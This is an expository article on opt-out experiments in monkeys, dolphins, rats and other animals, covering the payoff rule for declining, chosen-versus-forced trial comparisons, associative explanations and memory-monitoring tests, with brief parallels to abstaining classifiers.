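# Opting out when unsure: experiments with monkeys and infants, and what they suggest for AI agents

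## What it means to opt out, and when it pays

Opting out means declining a choice and taking something else instead, usually a small sure reward, a new trial or help. Since the 1990s psychologists have given animals, and later human infants, this option. They want to know whether a creature that cannot talk can tell when it is unsure and act on that, an ability they call metacognition. Engineers build the same option into AI systems and usually call it abstention.

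In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) gave two rhesus monkeys a task that they could sometimes opt out of. On each trial, a monkey watched a patch of moving dots for less than a second. Some of the dots drifted together in one of two opposite directions, and the rest moved at random. The dots vanished, and after a wait the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. It got a drink if it was correct, and no drink and a short time-out if it was wrong. On half of the trials, a third target appeared during the wait, and the monkey could look at that instead for a guaranteed drink about 80% as large. The monkeys chose the guaranteed drink more often when the motion was brief or when few dots moved together.

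Committing in such a trial means making the choice and accepting the consequences of being right or wrong. Confidence is the decision-maker's internal estimate of the probability that its choice is correct, and the threshold is the level of confidence below which it opts out. These terms describe quantities that a good decision has to depend on somehow, and using them doesn't imply that the monkey puts its doubt into anything like a thought.

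### The payoff rule

Suppose a correct choice pays r, an error costs c, and opting out pays s. If the choice is correct with probability p, then committing pays on average

p × r − (1 − p) × c

while opting out pays s every time. A decision-maker that wants as much reward as possible over many trials should commit only when the first amount is larger than s. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (r + c) > s + c, and therefore:

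commit only if p > (s + c) / (r + c)

The right-hand side is the threshold. The sum r + c is the difference between the payoffs for winning and losing, and s + c is the difference between the sure payoff and the payoff for losing. A larger sure payoff or a larger penalty for error raises the threshold.

If the monkey's full drink counts as 1 and we ignore the time-out, then r = 1, c = 0 and s = 0.8, so the threshold is 0.8. A monkey that is 70% sure of the direction should decline, even though it is more likely right than wrong, because judging the dots would earn it 0.7 of a drink on average and the sure target earns 0.8. Including the time-out raises the threshold slightly, to 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, if the lost time is worth a tenth of a drink.

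A quiz might give one point for a right answer, deduct three for a wrong one and give nothing for a blank. Here r = 1, c = 3 and s = 0, so the threshold is 3/4. A contestant who is less than 75% confident does better on average by leaving a blank, even though blanks earn nothing. This is why some designers of AI tests are interested in penalties for wrong answers.

The rule also explains why the size of the sure reward matters in experiments. In a choice between two options, a blind guess is right half the time, so p is at least 0.5. If errors carry no penalty and the sure reward is less than half the full one, a reward-maximiser never has a reason to opt out, however poor its evidence. Kiani and Shadlen adjusted the size of the sure drink so that their monkeys would take it on nearly half of the trials that offered it.

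The machine-learning version is Chow's rule, named after work that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) presents it as the best policy for a classifier that incurs a fixed penalty whenever it abstains. The classifier predicts the most likely label if its probability exceeds a threshold, and otherwise rejects the case. If the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct prediction and 0.2 for a rejection, the threshold is 0.8. The formula above gives the same answer with r = 0, c = 1 and s = −0.2. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the classifier only needs to know whether the probability is above the threshold. Here, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Likewise, an animal doesn't need a numerical probability, only an internal signal that tends to fall on the correct side of a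 threshold.

The animal also doesn't need to work out the point at which opting out becomes the better choice. According to *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, animals typically take many hundreds of trials to begin using the opt-out strategically. That gives them plenty of time to learn from experience how much reward each response brings, which is why critics suspect that opting out may be a trained habit that involves no monitoring of uncertainty.

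### Accuracy against coverage

A subject that declines the items it is least sure of can be more accurate on the rest, but it answers fewer items. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on five items and guesses at 50% on another five. If it must answer all ten, its expected accuracy is 72.5%. If it declines the five weak items, its expected accuracy on the rest is 95%, but its coverage, the share of items it answers, drops to half. The expected number of correct answers also falls, from 7.25 to 4.75, so a subject that earns a point for each right answer and loses nothing for a wrong answer or a blank should answer every item.

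The two sets of payoffs worked above change that. The table shows what four policies earn on the ten items.

| Policy | Coverage | Accuracy on items answered | Earnings with r = 1, c = 0, s = 0.8 | Earnings with r = 1, c = 3, s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all ten | 100% | 72.5% | 7.25 | −1.0 |
| Decline five at random | 50% | 72.5% | 7.63 | −0.5 |
| Decline the five weak items | 50% | 95% | 8.75 | 4.0 |
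| Decline all ten | 0% | – | 8.0 | 0 |

Declining the weak items earns the most under both schemes. But declining items at random also earns more than answering everything, and declining every item earns more still. A subject can therefore earn more by opting out even if it has no idea which items it knows, so an experimenter who looked only at earnings would be misled.

Payoffs are one way to set the balance between accuracy and coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two others, a limit on errors and a minimum coverage. If the limit is 10% errors, the subject should answer only the five strong items, because adding a single weak one would lower accuracy to 87.5%. If it must answer at least seven items, it should add two weak ones, for an accuracy of about 82%. The strictest limit allows no errors. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks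 in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with studying classifiers that meet this limit while covering as many cases as they can. Under this limit, the subject could answer none of these ten items, because it gets even the strong ones wrong one time in twenty.

### Chosen and forced trials

The standard way to test whether a subject declines the right items or declines at random is to withhold the opt-out on some trials. Experimenters then compare accuracy on these forced trials with accuracy on chosen trials, which the subject took although it could have declined. If the subject declines when it is likely to be wrong, it will be more accurate on chosen trials, because they contain more than their share of items it can get right. In the ten-item example, accuracy is 95% on chosen trials and 72.5% on forced trials.

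Declining at random cannot produce this gap. It removes the same share of strong and weak items, so accuracy on the rest stays at 72.5%. The gap equals the covariance, across trials, between taking a trial and the chance of being right on it, divided by the share of trials taken. If the two are uncorrelated, the gap is zero however often the subject opts out. Imperfect monitoring produces an intermediate gap. For example, a subject that declines four in five of the weak items and one in five of the strong ones would score 86% on chosen trials.

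In *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?*, Watson (2024) describes the usual criterion as subjects opting out more on difficult trials and performing worse when they cannot opt out. The second finding is stronger evidence, but a subject that knew from the start that a trial was forced might perform worse simply because it tried less hard. Kiani and Shadlen ruled this out by showing the sure target only after the dots had gone, so the monkey watched every display without knowing whether it could opt out.

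A subject might also opt out in response to a visible sign of difficulty, such as a sparse pattern of motion, and this alone would produce a gap in accuracy when easy and hard trials are mixed. Comparing trials of equal difficulty controls for this. Kiani and Shadlen found the gap at almost every strength and duration of motion. They found it even on trials that repeated an identical sequence of dots, where the monkey could not have used anything on the screen to predict which repeats it would get wrong.

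Finding no difference between a subject's accuracy on tests it chose to take and tests it was forced to take is weaker evidence against self-monitoring than finding a difference is for it. If the subject had the same 72.5% chance of being right on every item, the two accuracies would match even if it knew its chances perfectly, because it would have no basis for choosing some items over others. Monitoring helps only when the chances vary and some fall on each side of the threshold for opting out.

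Watson's own study simulates how this decision could evolve. Each simulated creature makes 100 choices between a sure reward of 1 and a task that gives R on success and nothing on failure. It inherits a fixed bias for or against the task, and a capacity, which takes resources to maintain, for judging its chance of success on each trial. It attempts the task if that judgement plus the bias is greater than 1/R, which is the rule above with c = 0 and s = 1. The capacity evolved where the chance of success varied widely from trial to trial. Where it varied little, the creatures did as well with a bias alone. The capacity evolved most strongly where the task was hard but well rewarded, with an average success rate of 25% and a reward more than twice the sure one. That makes sense because if R = 4, the threshold is 25%, equal to the average success rate, so neither always attempting the task nor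 always refusing it does well.

### Low confidence or dislike of risk

Psychologists divide metacognition into monitoring, which is noticing that one is unsure, and control, which is acting on it. Goldsmith and Koriat illustrated this division with a witness in court in their 2003 commentary, *Dolphins on the witness stand?* The witness retrieves an answer, assesses how likely it is to be right (monitoring), and then volunteers or withholds it (control). In their experiments, people who could withhold answers were substantially more accurate in the answers they gave than people who had to answer every question. Stronger incentives for accuracy made them withhold more answers, and the accuracy of the answers they still gave rose further.

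On this model, a witness can fail in four separate ways. They may remember little, fail to tell good memories from bad, set the threshold for answering too high or too low, or have an accurate sense of doubt but answer anyway. Goldsmith and Koriat found almost no sign of the last failure in undergraduates, but thought it might matter in elderly people and clinical patients.

An animal's opt-out rate therefore measures monitoring and control together, which makes it hard to interpret. If a monkey dislikes gambles and values the smaller drink at 0.9 of the full one instead of 0.8, its threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and it opts out more often even though its confidence hasn't changed. A monkey that likes gambling would opt out less often, and might seem to have no doubts. Watson mentions capuchin monkeys, which often fail opt-out tasks that other primates pass. One possible reason is that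 they tolerate more risk.

Comparing chosen and forced trials helps with part of this problem. A subject that dislikes risk but does not monitor its own certainty will decline strong and weak items alike, so there will be no gap in accuracy between the two kinds of trial. Forced trials also show whether a subject that declines often is worse at the task. But they cannot separate a cautious subject from one that underrates itself. In Watson's model, adding a bias of −0.1 to the judged chance of success has the same effect as raising the threshold by 0.1, so choices at one set of payoffs cannot distinguish the two. Separating them requires a measure of confidence that is independent of the decision to decline. People can rate their confidence. For animals, Goldsmith and Koriat suggested using hesitation and wavering, if researchers could measure them reliably. An experimenter could then change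 the incentives and see whether the threshold moved while confidence stayed the same.

Another objection is that animals in these tasks may weigh the risk of each option on a particular trial, or react to a feeling of anxiety, without being aware that they are uncertain. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) attributes this proposal to Carruthers and Williams. If the anxiety rises and falls with the quality of the evidence, it will produce better accuracy on trials the animal chooses to take, just as confidence would. The test shows that something inside the animal tracks its chance of being right, but not whether the animal is aware of it.

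### Looking again, asking and discounting

Declining is one of several ways to respond to uncertainty, and an animal can also look again. Subias and colleagues describe a task in which an experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in view of the animal and sometimes behind a barrier. All the great apes tend to bend down and peer into the tubes more often when they have not seen where the food went. In *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, some monkeys cut down on unnecessary looking when it took more effort and others looked more when the food was better, though only one monkey did both.

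Whether a second look is better than opting out also depends on the payoffs. Suppose a monkey is 60% sure of the dots and can opt out for a sure drink worth 0.8. If it can raise its chance of being right to 95% by giving up 0.1 of a drink for another look, looking and then committing is worth 0.85 and is the best option. If it has to give up 0.2, looking and then committing is worth only 0.75, and the monkey should take the sure drink.

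A child can ask someone, which, like a second look, can provide more information if that person is willing and reliable. The decision-maker can also give an unreliable source less weight, as a person feeling for a step in poor light relies more on their foot than their eyes. This need not interrupt the action. It changes the estimate behind the decision-maker's confidence, which may then be high enough to commit.

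In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) list uncertainty among the internal signals that regulate behaviour in infants and primates. They include two of these responses to it, saying that uncertainty governs how the senses combine and that it "halts exploitation (opt-out)". Exploitation means acting on what one already believes in order to collect reward, while exploration means acting to learn more, perhaps giving up reward now. "Halts exploitation" fits a monkey that stops acting on its own reading of the dots. It fits less well if it suggests that the monkey has begun to explore, since a monkey that takes the sure drink still collects a known reward and learns nothing more about which way the dots went. The ape that peers into a tube and the child who asks are exploring, because both are trying to learn more.

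## Monkeys that skip hard visual judgements

Experiments that gave animals an opt-out began in 1995 with a bottlenose dolphin and a test of pitch. J. David Smith and his co-workers played the dolphin a repeating tone. One response was correct if the tone was at 2,100 Hz, and another if it was lower, from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A third response replaced the trial with an easier one. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, report that the dolphin used this third response most for tones 14 Hz below the 2,100 Hz tone. That gap is about an eighth of a semitone, close to the smallest difference he could detect. People who took the same test behaved almost identically.

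The dolphin also showed his doubt by slowing down and wavering on hard trials. On easy trials he swam at the response paddles so fast that his bow wave sometimes soaked the electronics. Goldsmith and Koriat wanted researchers to measure independent signs of low confidence such as this hesitation, which peaked at the same tones as the opt-outs. But those tones had also brought the dolphin mostly time-outs and little food, so he may simply have learned to dislike them.

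### The sparse-or-dense task

Most of the later work used rhesus macaques and a computer screen. In a typical version, the screen shows a box of white pixels scattered at random on a black background. The number of pixels varies over 60 levels, and the monkey should answer "sparse" for the lower 30 and "dense" for the upper 30. A correct answer earns food, and a wrong one starts a time-out in which the monkey can earn nothing. A third response ends the trial with neither food nor time-out and brings up the next box, which may be just as hard.

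One macaque completed about 3,000 of these trials. He answered "sparse" for nearly all the emptiest boxes and "dense" for nearly all the fullest, and he opted out most often around levels 30 and 31, where the two categories meet.

Because of the time-out, declining can be worthwhile even if it earns nothing, just as skipping a question can be in a quiz that deducts points for errors. Suppose the monkey earns one piece of food every ten seconds on average. It misses two pieces during a 20-second time-out, so in the payoff rule r = 1, c = 2 and s = 0. The threshold is 2/3, and the monkey should decline any box it is less than 67% sure of.

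The closest comparison with people comes from a harder variant that Shields, Smith and Washburn published in 1997. Two macaques and six people saw two boxes of pixels side by side and judged whether their densities were the same or different. The experimenters used several overall levels of density, so a subject could not succeed by looking at only one box. They also kept adjusting the size of the difference to keep the task hard. Both species opted out most near the boundary between "same" and "different", and Smith and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between their results.

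### The associative account

The view that opting out is merely a trained habit is called the associative account. The sparse-or-dense task is well suited to teaching such a habit, because boxes near the boundary lead to the most errors and so to the most time-outs. A monkey could come to find these boxes unpleasant and opt out whenever it sees one. Its opt-outs would then peak at the boundary even if it never registered any doubt. Many experiments also give the animal a small reward for opting out, which is another reason for it to do so.

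Smith's own group put this idea into a formal model in 2008. It led Jonathon Crystal to change his mind about a 2007 study in which he and Allison Foote had reported that rats seemed to know when they were unsure. In *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*, Crystal (2019) explains that the model undermined this conclusion because it produces the supposed signs of metacognition even though it has no metacognition.

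In the model, each response has a strength, and the animal makes the strongest one. "Sparse" is strongest for the emptiest box and weakens as boxes get fuller, while "dense" does the reverse. Opting out has the same low strength at every level. Suppose that "sparse" has a strength of 1 at level 1 and halves every ten levels, that "dense" does the same from level 60 down, and that opting out has a strength of 0.165. The animal then opts out only when a box looks to it like level 27 to level 34.

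The model also produces the gap in accuracy between chosen and forced trials, because noisy perception makes the same box look fuller on some trials than on others. When a box at level 28 looks like level 22, the model predicts a "sparse" response, which is correct. When the box looks like level 32, the model predicts opting out if that option is available, and an incorrect "dense" response on a forced trial. So even a gap on repeats of an identical display, such as the one Kiani and Shadlen found with moving dots, doesn't rule the model out.

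In *Metacognition in animals*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti derive much the same behaviour from a model in which the animal learns the average reward for each response to a stimulus as it perceives it, then picks the response with the highest average. They tested the model on Foote and Crystal's rats, which heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds and classified it as short or long. A correct answer earned six food pellets, an error earned none, and declining earned three. A rat that valued pellets in proportion to their number would have no reason to decline, since even a random guess earns three pellets on average.

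The rats did decline, and Jozefowiez and colleagues explain this by risk aversion, supposing that six pellets are worth less than twice as much to a rat as three. In their best fit, the value of a reward is its size raised to the power 0.46, so three pellets are worth about 73% as much as six. The rat should therefore decline whenever it is less than about 73% sure of its answer. The model declined more often as the noises got harder to classify, and it was more accurate on chosen trials than on forced ones. The fit was imperfect because the model showed this gap in accuracy at every duration, while the rats showed it only for the hardest.

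Le Pelley's *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals* (2012) presents a third model, which uses simple reinforcement learning, in which rewards and penalties gradually change how strongly each stimulus triggers each response. According to Crystal, the model reproduces the main results from Foote and Crystal's rats and from several of the monkey experiments.

These models show that the usual pattern of opting out does not require a separate faculty of metacognition. They are weaker evidence that the animal has no measure of its own uncertainty. A monkey that monitored its doubt, and declined whenever a box looked to be within 3.5 levels of the boundary, would make the same choices as the response-strength model in the example above. In the payoff model, the value of an answer is the reward multiplied by the probability that the answer is right, given how the stimulus looked. Confidence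 in this model is that probability, even if the animal arrives at it by remembering what was rewarded in the past. Since both kinds of model can fit the same curve, researchers have tried to separate them by changing what the animal has a chance to learn.

### Taking away the cues and rewards

The same-different task rules out the simplest associative explanation, that the monkeys learned to avoid particular boxes, because a box of a given density could belong to an easy pair or a hard one. An associationist can reply that the difference between the two boxes is itself a stimulus, and that small differences had led to time-outs. Smith and colleagues object that if every relation and every faint memory counts as a stimulus, the associative account also covers human doubt and no longer distinguishes anything. They also argue that near the limit of perception there is no distinct stimulus to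 which a habit could be tied. In a hearing test with a barely audible sound, the sound is either present or absent, with nothing in between as orange is between red and yellow. That is true of the sounds, but the listener's impression of them still varies by degrees, and the response-strength model requires only the impression.

In 2006 Smith's group tried to break the link between each box and its consequences. Monkeys judged a whole block of boxes before getting any feedback, then received all the food they had earned, followed by all the time-outs, so they could not tell which answer had led to which result. One of the two monkeys still opted out sensibly, and kept doing so when the experimenters moved him to new ranges of density.

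The task had 26 levels of density, and the true boundary lay between levels 13 and 14, but this monkey behaved as if it lay at level 9. He was therefore right 95% of the time at level 6 but only 24% of the time at level 13, where he usually answered "dense" to a sparse box. Yet he declined the two levels equally often. If he had been avoiding the boxes that brought him the most time-outs, he would have declined level 13 far more often. His opting out instead depended on how far a box was from his own mistaken boundary.

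This result is strong evidence against a learned aversion to punished boxes, at least in one monkey. It also shows that an animal can monitor how clear-cut a decision feels and still be badly wrong about its chances of being right. But it doesn't rule out the response-strength model, which requires the animal to learn the right answers only at the two extremes, with the strength of each answer fading in between. This monkey could have learned those answers from the brief immediate feedback the experimenters gave on the easiest boxes whenever they changed the range. Crystal maintains that the model can explain the results with delayed and reordered feedback.

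Beran, Smith and colleagues removed the reward for opting out in another 2006 experiment. Two macaques judged whether an array had more or fewer dots than a central number, which they never saw and which ranged from three to seven across sessions. Opting out brought no food, hint or easier trial, only the next array at random. The monkeys still opted out most for numbers next to the central one, where they also made the most errors, and the attraction of a sure reward cannot explain this pattern.

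Jozefowiez and colleagues find the demand for an unrewarded opt-out puzzling, because even someone who knows that they don't know the answer should take a test when errors carry no penalty. But the macaques faced time-outs for errors, which they could avoid by declining. An associative theorist can say that this benefit reinforces the habit of opting out. Smith and colleagues answer that opting out brings the next reward sooner only if the animal does it on the right trials. An animal that opted out every time would never be fed. To benefit, it needs some way to tell which trials are likely to go wrong, and faster rewards don't explain how it could do that.

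Couchman and colleagues tested whether monkeys would still opt out of hard trials when the kind of picture changed. They moved monkeys from judging density to judging the length of lines or the flatness of ellipses, again without feedback on each trial. In some of the new tasks the monkeys could not use the brightness of the display, but they still opted out of the hardest trials, so they were not repeating a response learned for middling densities. Le Pelley's model nonetheless reproduces the pattern. Jozefowiez and colleagues say their own model can handle a move to a new kind of judgement if the animal generalises from one to the other. They concede it may fail where such generalisation is implausible, as when monkeys learned to bet on their answers in a perceptual task and then bet appropriately in a memory task. They add that their model's failure would not prove metacognition.

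Another experiment from Smith's group is harder to explain with these models. The researchers gave macaques a second task to do while they judged the boxes, which disrupted opting out far more than it disrupted the "sparse" and "dense" answers. Subias and colleagues note that a competing mental load can impair a monkey's judgements of confidence without reducing its accuracy on the main task. If all three responses came from one competition between learned strengths, it is not obvious why the second task would affect one of them so much more. The result suggests that opting out draws on attention or working memory in a way that a practised classification does not.

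Most researchers now accept that simple association cannot explain everything these monkeys do. Beran (2019), in *Animal Metacognition*, says the earlier dispute has largely subsided, though Crystal still urges caution. Crystal wants anyone proposing a new test to check first whether existing models can pass it, and he wants defenders of metacognition to specify each stage of processing in a model of their own. That seems fair, since "the monkey monitors its uncertainty" predicts little until someone says what signal it monitors and how.

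### Capuchins and the appeal of a gamble

Tufted capuchins, which are South American monkeys, behaved differently from the macaques. Beran and colleagues gave six of them two versions of the sparse-or-dense task. In one version, the third response was the usual opt-out. In the other, it meant "middle" and could earn food when chosen for a box of medium density. The capuchins quickly made good use of "middle" but hardly ever opted out, although the medium-density boxes were the same in both versions.

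The experimenters then increased the penalty for an error. They lengthened the time-out to 90 seconds, long enough for about 30 trials, and removed the easiest boxes so that the monkeys could no longer rely on them. Five of the six monkeys still almost never used the opt-out. The sixth began to use it, perhaps because he had started treating it as another "middle" response after switching repeatedly between the two versions.

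Smith and colleagues took this as evidence against the associative account. The capuchins could learn to give a third response to middling boxes, so if opting out were the same kind of habit, they should have learned that too. This follows only if a capuchin that noticed its own uncertainty, or had learned which boxes led to delays, would want to opt out, but it might prefer to guess.

A later experiment made guessing less attractive by having capuchins and rhesus macaques find the largest of six shapes on a screen, where a blind guess is right only about 17% of the time. The monkeys could opt out of any trial. All the macaques, including some that had never used an opt-out before, avoided the hardest trials. Most of the capuchins now opted out sometimes, though less often than the macaques.

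The payoff rule shows why this points to a tolerance for risk. Suppose a capuchin likes gambling enough that it opts out only when its chance of being right is below a threshold of 0.4. In a two-choice task that chance never falls below 0.5, so the capuchin will never opt out, however well it tracks its own uncertainty. With six choices, its chance on the hardest trials can fall to 0.17, so it will start opting out even though its threshold hasn't changed. A macaque with a threshold of 0.67 will opt out in both tasks, and more often than the capuchin.

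A capuchin that couldn't tell hard trials from easy ones might also opt out more when its overall winnings fell, so a higher opt-out rate alone doesn't show that it can tell them apart. A 2016 experiment that Subias and colleagues describe gives stronger evidence. A change in the rewards led capuchins to opt out more on the trials where they were less likely to succeed, though still not often. In a separate study, ten capuchins that chose between a safe option and a risky one were prone to take the risk, so the early experiments probably underestimated what capuchins can monitor. But risk tolerance may not be the whole explanation. When looking for hidden food takes more effort, apes and macaques mainly cut out the looks they don't need, whereas capuchins look less even when they haven't seen where the food went.

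If capuchins avoid the opt-out because they like to gamble, their failure to use it no longer shows that macaques rely on something other than association. Crystal objects more generally that a species' failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because a better test may reverse the result.

### Which other species pass

Pigeons illustrate his point. Smith and colleagues wrote in 2009 that pigeons had consistently failed to show that they monitor uncertainty, even when experimenters rewarded them for opting out. Ten years later, Beran cited several positive results, including evidence that pigeons were more accurate on memory tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. The evidence for rats has also grown, although Crystal remains unconvinced.

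Subias and colleagues (2024) find strong evidence of the ability in rhesus macaques, chimpanzees, orangutans and gorillas, all of which have succeeded on more than one kind of test with suitable controls. They rate the evidence as moderate for bonobos, Japanese macaques, lion-tailed macaques, Guinea baboons and capuchins. Researchers have tried only one kind of test with each of these except capuchins, usually one in which the animal can look for hidden food. Lemurs have shown little sign of the ability, but the only study of them used transparent tubes, which the animals may not have understood, and looking into the tubes may have taken too little effort to be worth avoiding.

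The methods differ too much between species to rank them from these results. Macaques have usually had long training on computers, while apes have had a few trials with cups and tubes. Many of the ape results therefore show whether apes look for information, and are weaker evidence of whether they would decline a choice.

### Being unsure and knowing it

Some philosophers accept that the monkeys do more than follow learned associations but deny that this is metacognition. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers endorses the case Smith's group made against associative explanations. But he notes that "metacognition" can refer to any process under executive control, the flexible, deliberate control that lets an animal weigh its options. It can also refer to metarepresentation, which is having thoughts about one's own mental states. A monkey could have executive control without metarepresentation.

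Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, argue that animals opt out by estimating risk, which doesn't require thoughts about their own minds. A monkey that judges a box of middling density to be a bad bet is thinking about the box and the likely reward, whereas the thought "I can't tell whether this is sparse" is about the monkey's own mind. According to Subias and colleagues, Perner similarly distinguishes being in a state, such as uncertainty, from knowing that one is in it.

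Some evidence from people also supports Carruthers and Williams. Beran summarises a study by Nicholson, Williams and colleagues in which participants took an opt-out task like the monkeys' and also reported their confidence aloud. Performance on the two tasks had little or no relation. Autistic participants did as well as others on the opt-out task but worse at reporting their confidence, and the reports were related to how well people understood other minds. These results are good evidence that the two tasks measure different abilities in humans, but they cannot show that monkeys have only one of those abilities.

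Proust (2019) defends a middle position. She holds that animals and young children can monitor how well they are perceiving or remembering without representing these as mental states, and she calls this procedural metacognition. Carruthers and Williams would call it first-order cognition, meaning thinking about the world rather than about thought. Part of this disagreement is over what counts as "metacognition". Kiani and Shadlen's results with repeated displays suggest that a monkey's estimate of risk depends partly on the state of its own evidence. If so, the estimate carries information about the monkey's own mind, whether or not the monkey has a concept of a mind.

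In experiments, interfering with part of a monkey's frontal cortex can impair its confidence judgements without making it any worse at the task, which suggests that the two processes are partly separate. But a monkey could still rely on a confidence judgement without knowing that it was unsure.

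## Monkeys that decline memory tests

When a monkey opts out of judging a box of pixels, the box is still in front of it, so a critic can say the monkey is reacting to the box. In a memory test, the monkey sees a picture, the picture disappears, and later the monkey decides whether to be tested on it. If the trials it remembers look the same as the trials it has forgotten, it needs something other than the screen to tell them apart.

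Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, calls information public if an onlooker could use it as well as the animal, and private if only the animal has access to it. For example, a psychologist's friend can guess as well as the psychologist whether she could answer a six-year-old's questions about psychology, but only the psychologist can find out whether the title of B. F. Skinner's first book comes to mind. To show that a monkey uses private information, an experimenter has to rule out the public kinds.

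### Hampton's 2001 experiment

Robert Hampton tested the memory of two rhesus monkeys using a touch screen. A monkey studied one image, waited, and then had to pick the same image out of four. Hampton gradually lengthened the wait until the monkeys scored well above the 25% they could get by guessing but still made many errors. Each monkey therefore remembered the image on some trials and had forgotten it on others.

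He then let the monkeys opt out on two thirds of the trials. At the end of the wait, before any test images appeared, the monkey saw two icons. Touching one started the test, which earned a favourite food if the monkey answered correctly. Touching the other cancelled the test and always earned a less desirable food. On the remaining third, only the icon that started the test appeared, so the monkey had to take the test.

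The monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they were forced to take. They saw new images every day, so they could not have learned to avoid particular ones. But a noise, an itch or grooming during the wait might have made a monkey forget, and it might have learned that tests after such interruptions rarely earned a reward.

Hampton checked this with probe trials on which he showed no image before the wait. The monkeys declined the great majority of them. If they had been using noises or itches as their cue, they would have declined at their usual rate, because these were no more likely on probe trials than on others. The monkeys also declined more often after long waits than after short ones. According to *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, they stayed accurate even after long waits when they had the option to decline.

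Hampton had set two criteria. A monkey should be more accurate when it can decline a test, and it should decline most often when the experimenter has weakened its memory. One monkey met both criteria in every condition, and the other met them in all but one condition.

A monkey might instead tell from its posture or general arousal whether it has been paying attention, and decline when it hasn't. This would explain the probe trials only if seeing an image is what makes the monkey attentive. Hampton thinks it more likely that the monkeys assessed their own memories, but he reaches this conclusion tentatively, by ruling out alternatives. The assessment could be as simple as detecting that some memory is present, without recalling its content, or judging how vivid a recalled image is.

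### Response competition

In 1998, before Hampton's experiment, Smith, Shields and Washburn let two monkeys decline a memory test. They showed the monkeys lists of four shapes, then a single shape that might or might not have been on the list. The monkeys remembered the first and last shapes on a list best, as people do, and declined more often when tested on the middle ones. Nothing about a shape revealed its place in the list, so this difference was good evidence that the monkeys weren't responding to a visible cue. But both monkeys declined most often when the shape had not been on the list, and one of them was quite accurate on those trials, so it was declining tests it would probably have passed. The option to decline also appeared at the same time as the test, which allows another explanation for the monkeys' choices.

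Another possible explanation is what Hampton calls response competition. A monkey that knows the answer reaches for it at once. A monkey that doesn't know hesitates, which gives it time to do something else, such as touch the opt-out. It would then decline more often when it has forgotten the answer, even though it has not assessed its memory. Unlike the associative account, this explanation doesn't require the monkey to learn which trials go badly.

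Suppose a monkey takes one second to answer if it remembers an image and three if it has forgotten, and has a one-in-five chance of touching the opt-out in each second before it answers. It will decline 20% of the trials it remembers and 49% of those it has forgotten. If it has forgotten half of the images and guesses among four choices on those, it will be right on 62.5% of forced trials and 71% of the trials it chooses to take. This gap in accuracy usually counts as evidence that a monkey monitors its memory, but here it would come entirely from the monkey taking longer to answer when it has forgotten.

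If the monkey has to choose between taking the test and opting out before the test images appear, a strong memory can't trigger a quick answer before it can opt out, because there is no answer on the screen to touch. The monkey also can't use its hesitation over the images as a sign that it is about to make a mistake.

Asking for the decision after the answer solves only one of these problems. In experiments by Kornell, Son and Terrace, monkeys answered first and then bet tokens on whether they were right. This order kept the bet from competing with the answer, but slower answers were more often wrong and were more often followed by small bets, so the monkeys could have based their bets on how quickly they had answered.

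### New tests of the same ability

Hampton's experiment used only two monkeys, so it mattered whether others would do the same. Templer and Hampton report tests on six more in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (2012), and Templer describes these tests in detail in *Memory Monitoring in Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta)* (2009). The experimenter hid two raisins under one of four cups while the monkey watched, then blocked its view for between 6 and 48 seconds, depending on the monkey. Choosing the correct cup earned the two raisins, and a wrong choice earned nothing. The monkey could instead decline the test by sliding a panel aside, which earned one raisin for certain. Declining therefore earned more on average whenever the monkey was less than 50% sure of the correct cup. A blind guess among the four cups would earn half a raisin on average.

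The monkeys were right on 80% of the tests they chose to take and 61% of those they were forced to take. But they found the two nearer cups easier, and declined more often when the raisins were under the farther cups. When Templer analysed near and far cups separately, the difference between chosen and forced tests was no longer significant. The monkeys might have learned only that they were less likely to succeed with the far cups.

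Three further experiments changed how well the monkeys could remember:

- On some trials the experimenter hid nothing. The monkeys declined 96% of these, against 31% of ordinary trials. The difference was already clear in the first session, and two of the monkeys never took one of these tests, so they could not have learned from failing them.
- The experimenter mixed very short and very long waits with the usual ones. After 3 seconds, the monkeys were right on 92% of forced tests and declined fewer than 1% of the tests they could refuse. After 96 seconds, they were right on 29% and declined 91%.
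- With waits long enough to make the task hard, the experimenter sometimes lifted the cup a second time to show the raisins again. The monkeys declined 33% of these tests, compared with 56% when they had seen the raisins once.

A monkey that simply declined whenever something odd happened would have declined more of the trials with a repeated showing. All six declined fewer, though for one the difference was only 48% against 50%. A habit of declining after long waits could explain the results of the second experiment but not those of the others, because their waits were the same for both kinds of trial.

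After 96-second waits, two monkeys were significantly more accurate on the tests they chose than on those they were forced to take, which suggests that they could pick out the rare trials they still remembered. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because one of the two chose only one test at that delay and happened to get it right.

The monkeys could reach the panel and the cups at the same time, so response competition could explain all three results. A monkey that has seen no raisins has no particular cup to reach for, and one that has seen them twice has a stronger tendency to reach for the right cup. Hiding places also allow a monkey to keep track of the food without remembering where it is. In early memory experiments by Hunter, animals sometimes kept their bodies turned towards the door that hid food. A monkey could do the same with a cup, and decline the test when it wasn't facing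 any of them. It couldn't do this with a picture that will reappear among three others. Templer's experiments are therefore good evidence against explanations based on visible cues or a dislike of novelty, but Hampton's original design is still better evidence against response competition.

Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, asked whether monkeys can also monitor how well they remember a sequence. Six monkeys saw five images, drawn at random from a set of 6,000, one after another. The memory test was to pick which of two of those images had appeared first. The test was harder when the two images had been close together in the list, and the monkeys declined these harder tests more often. They were also more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take.

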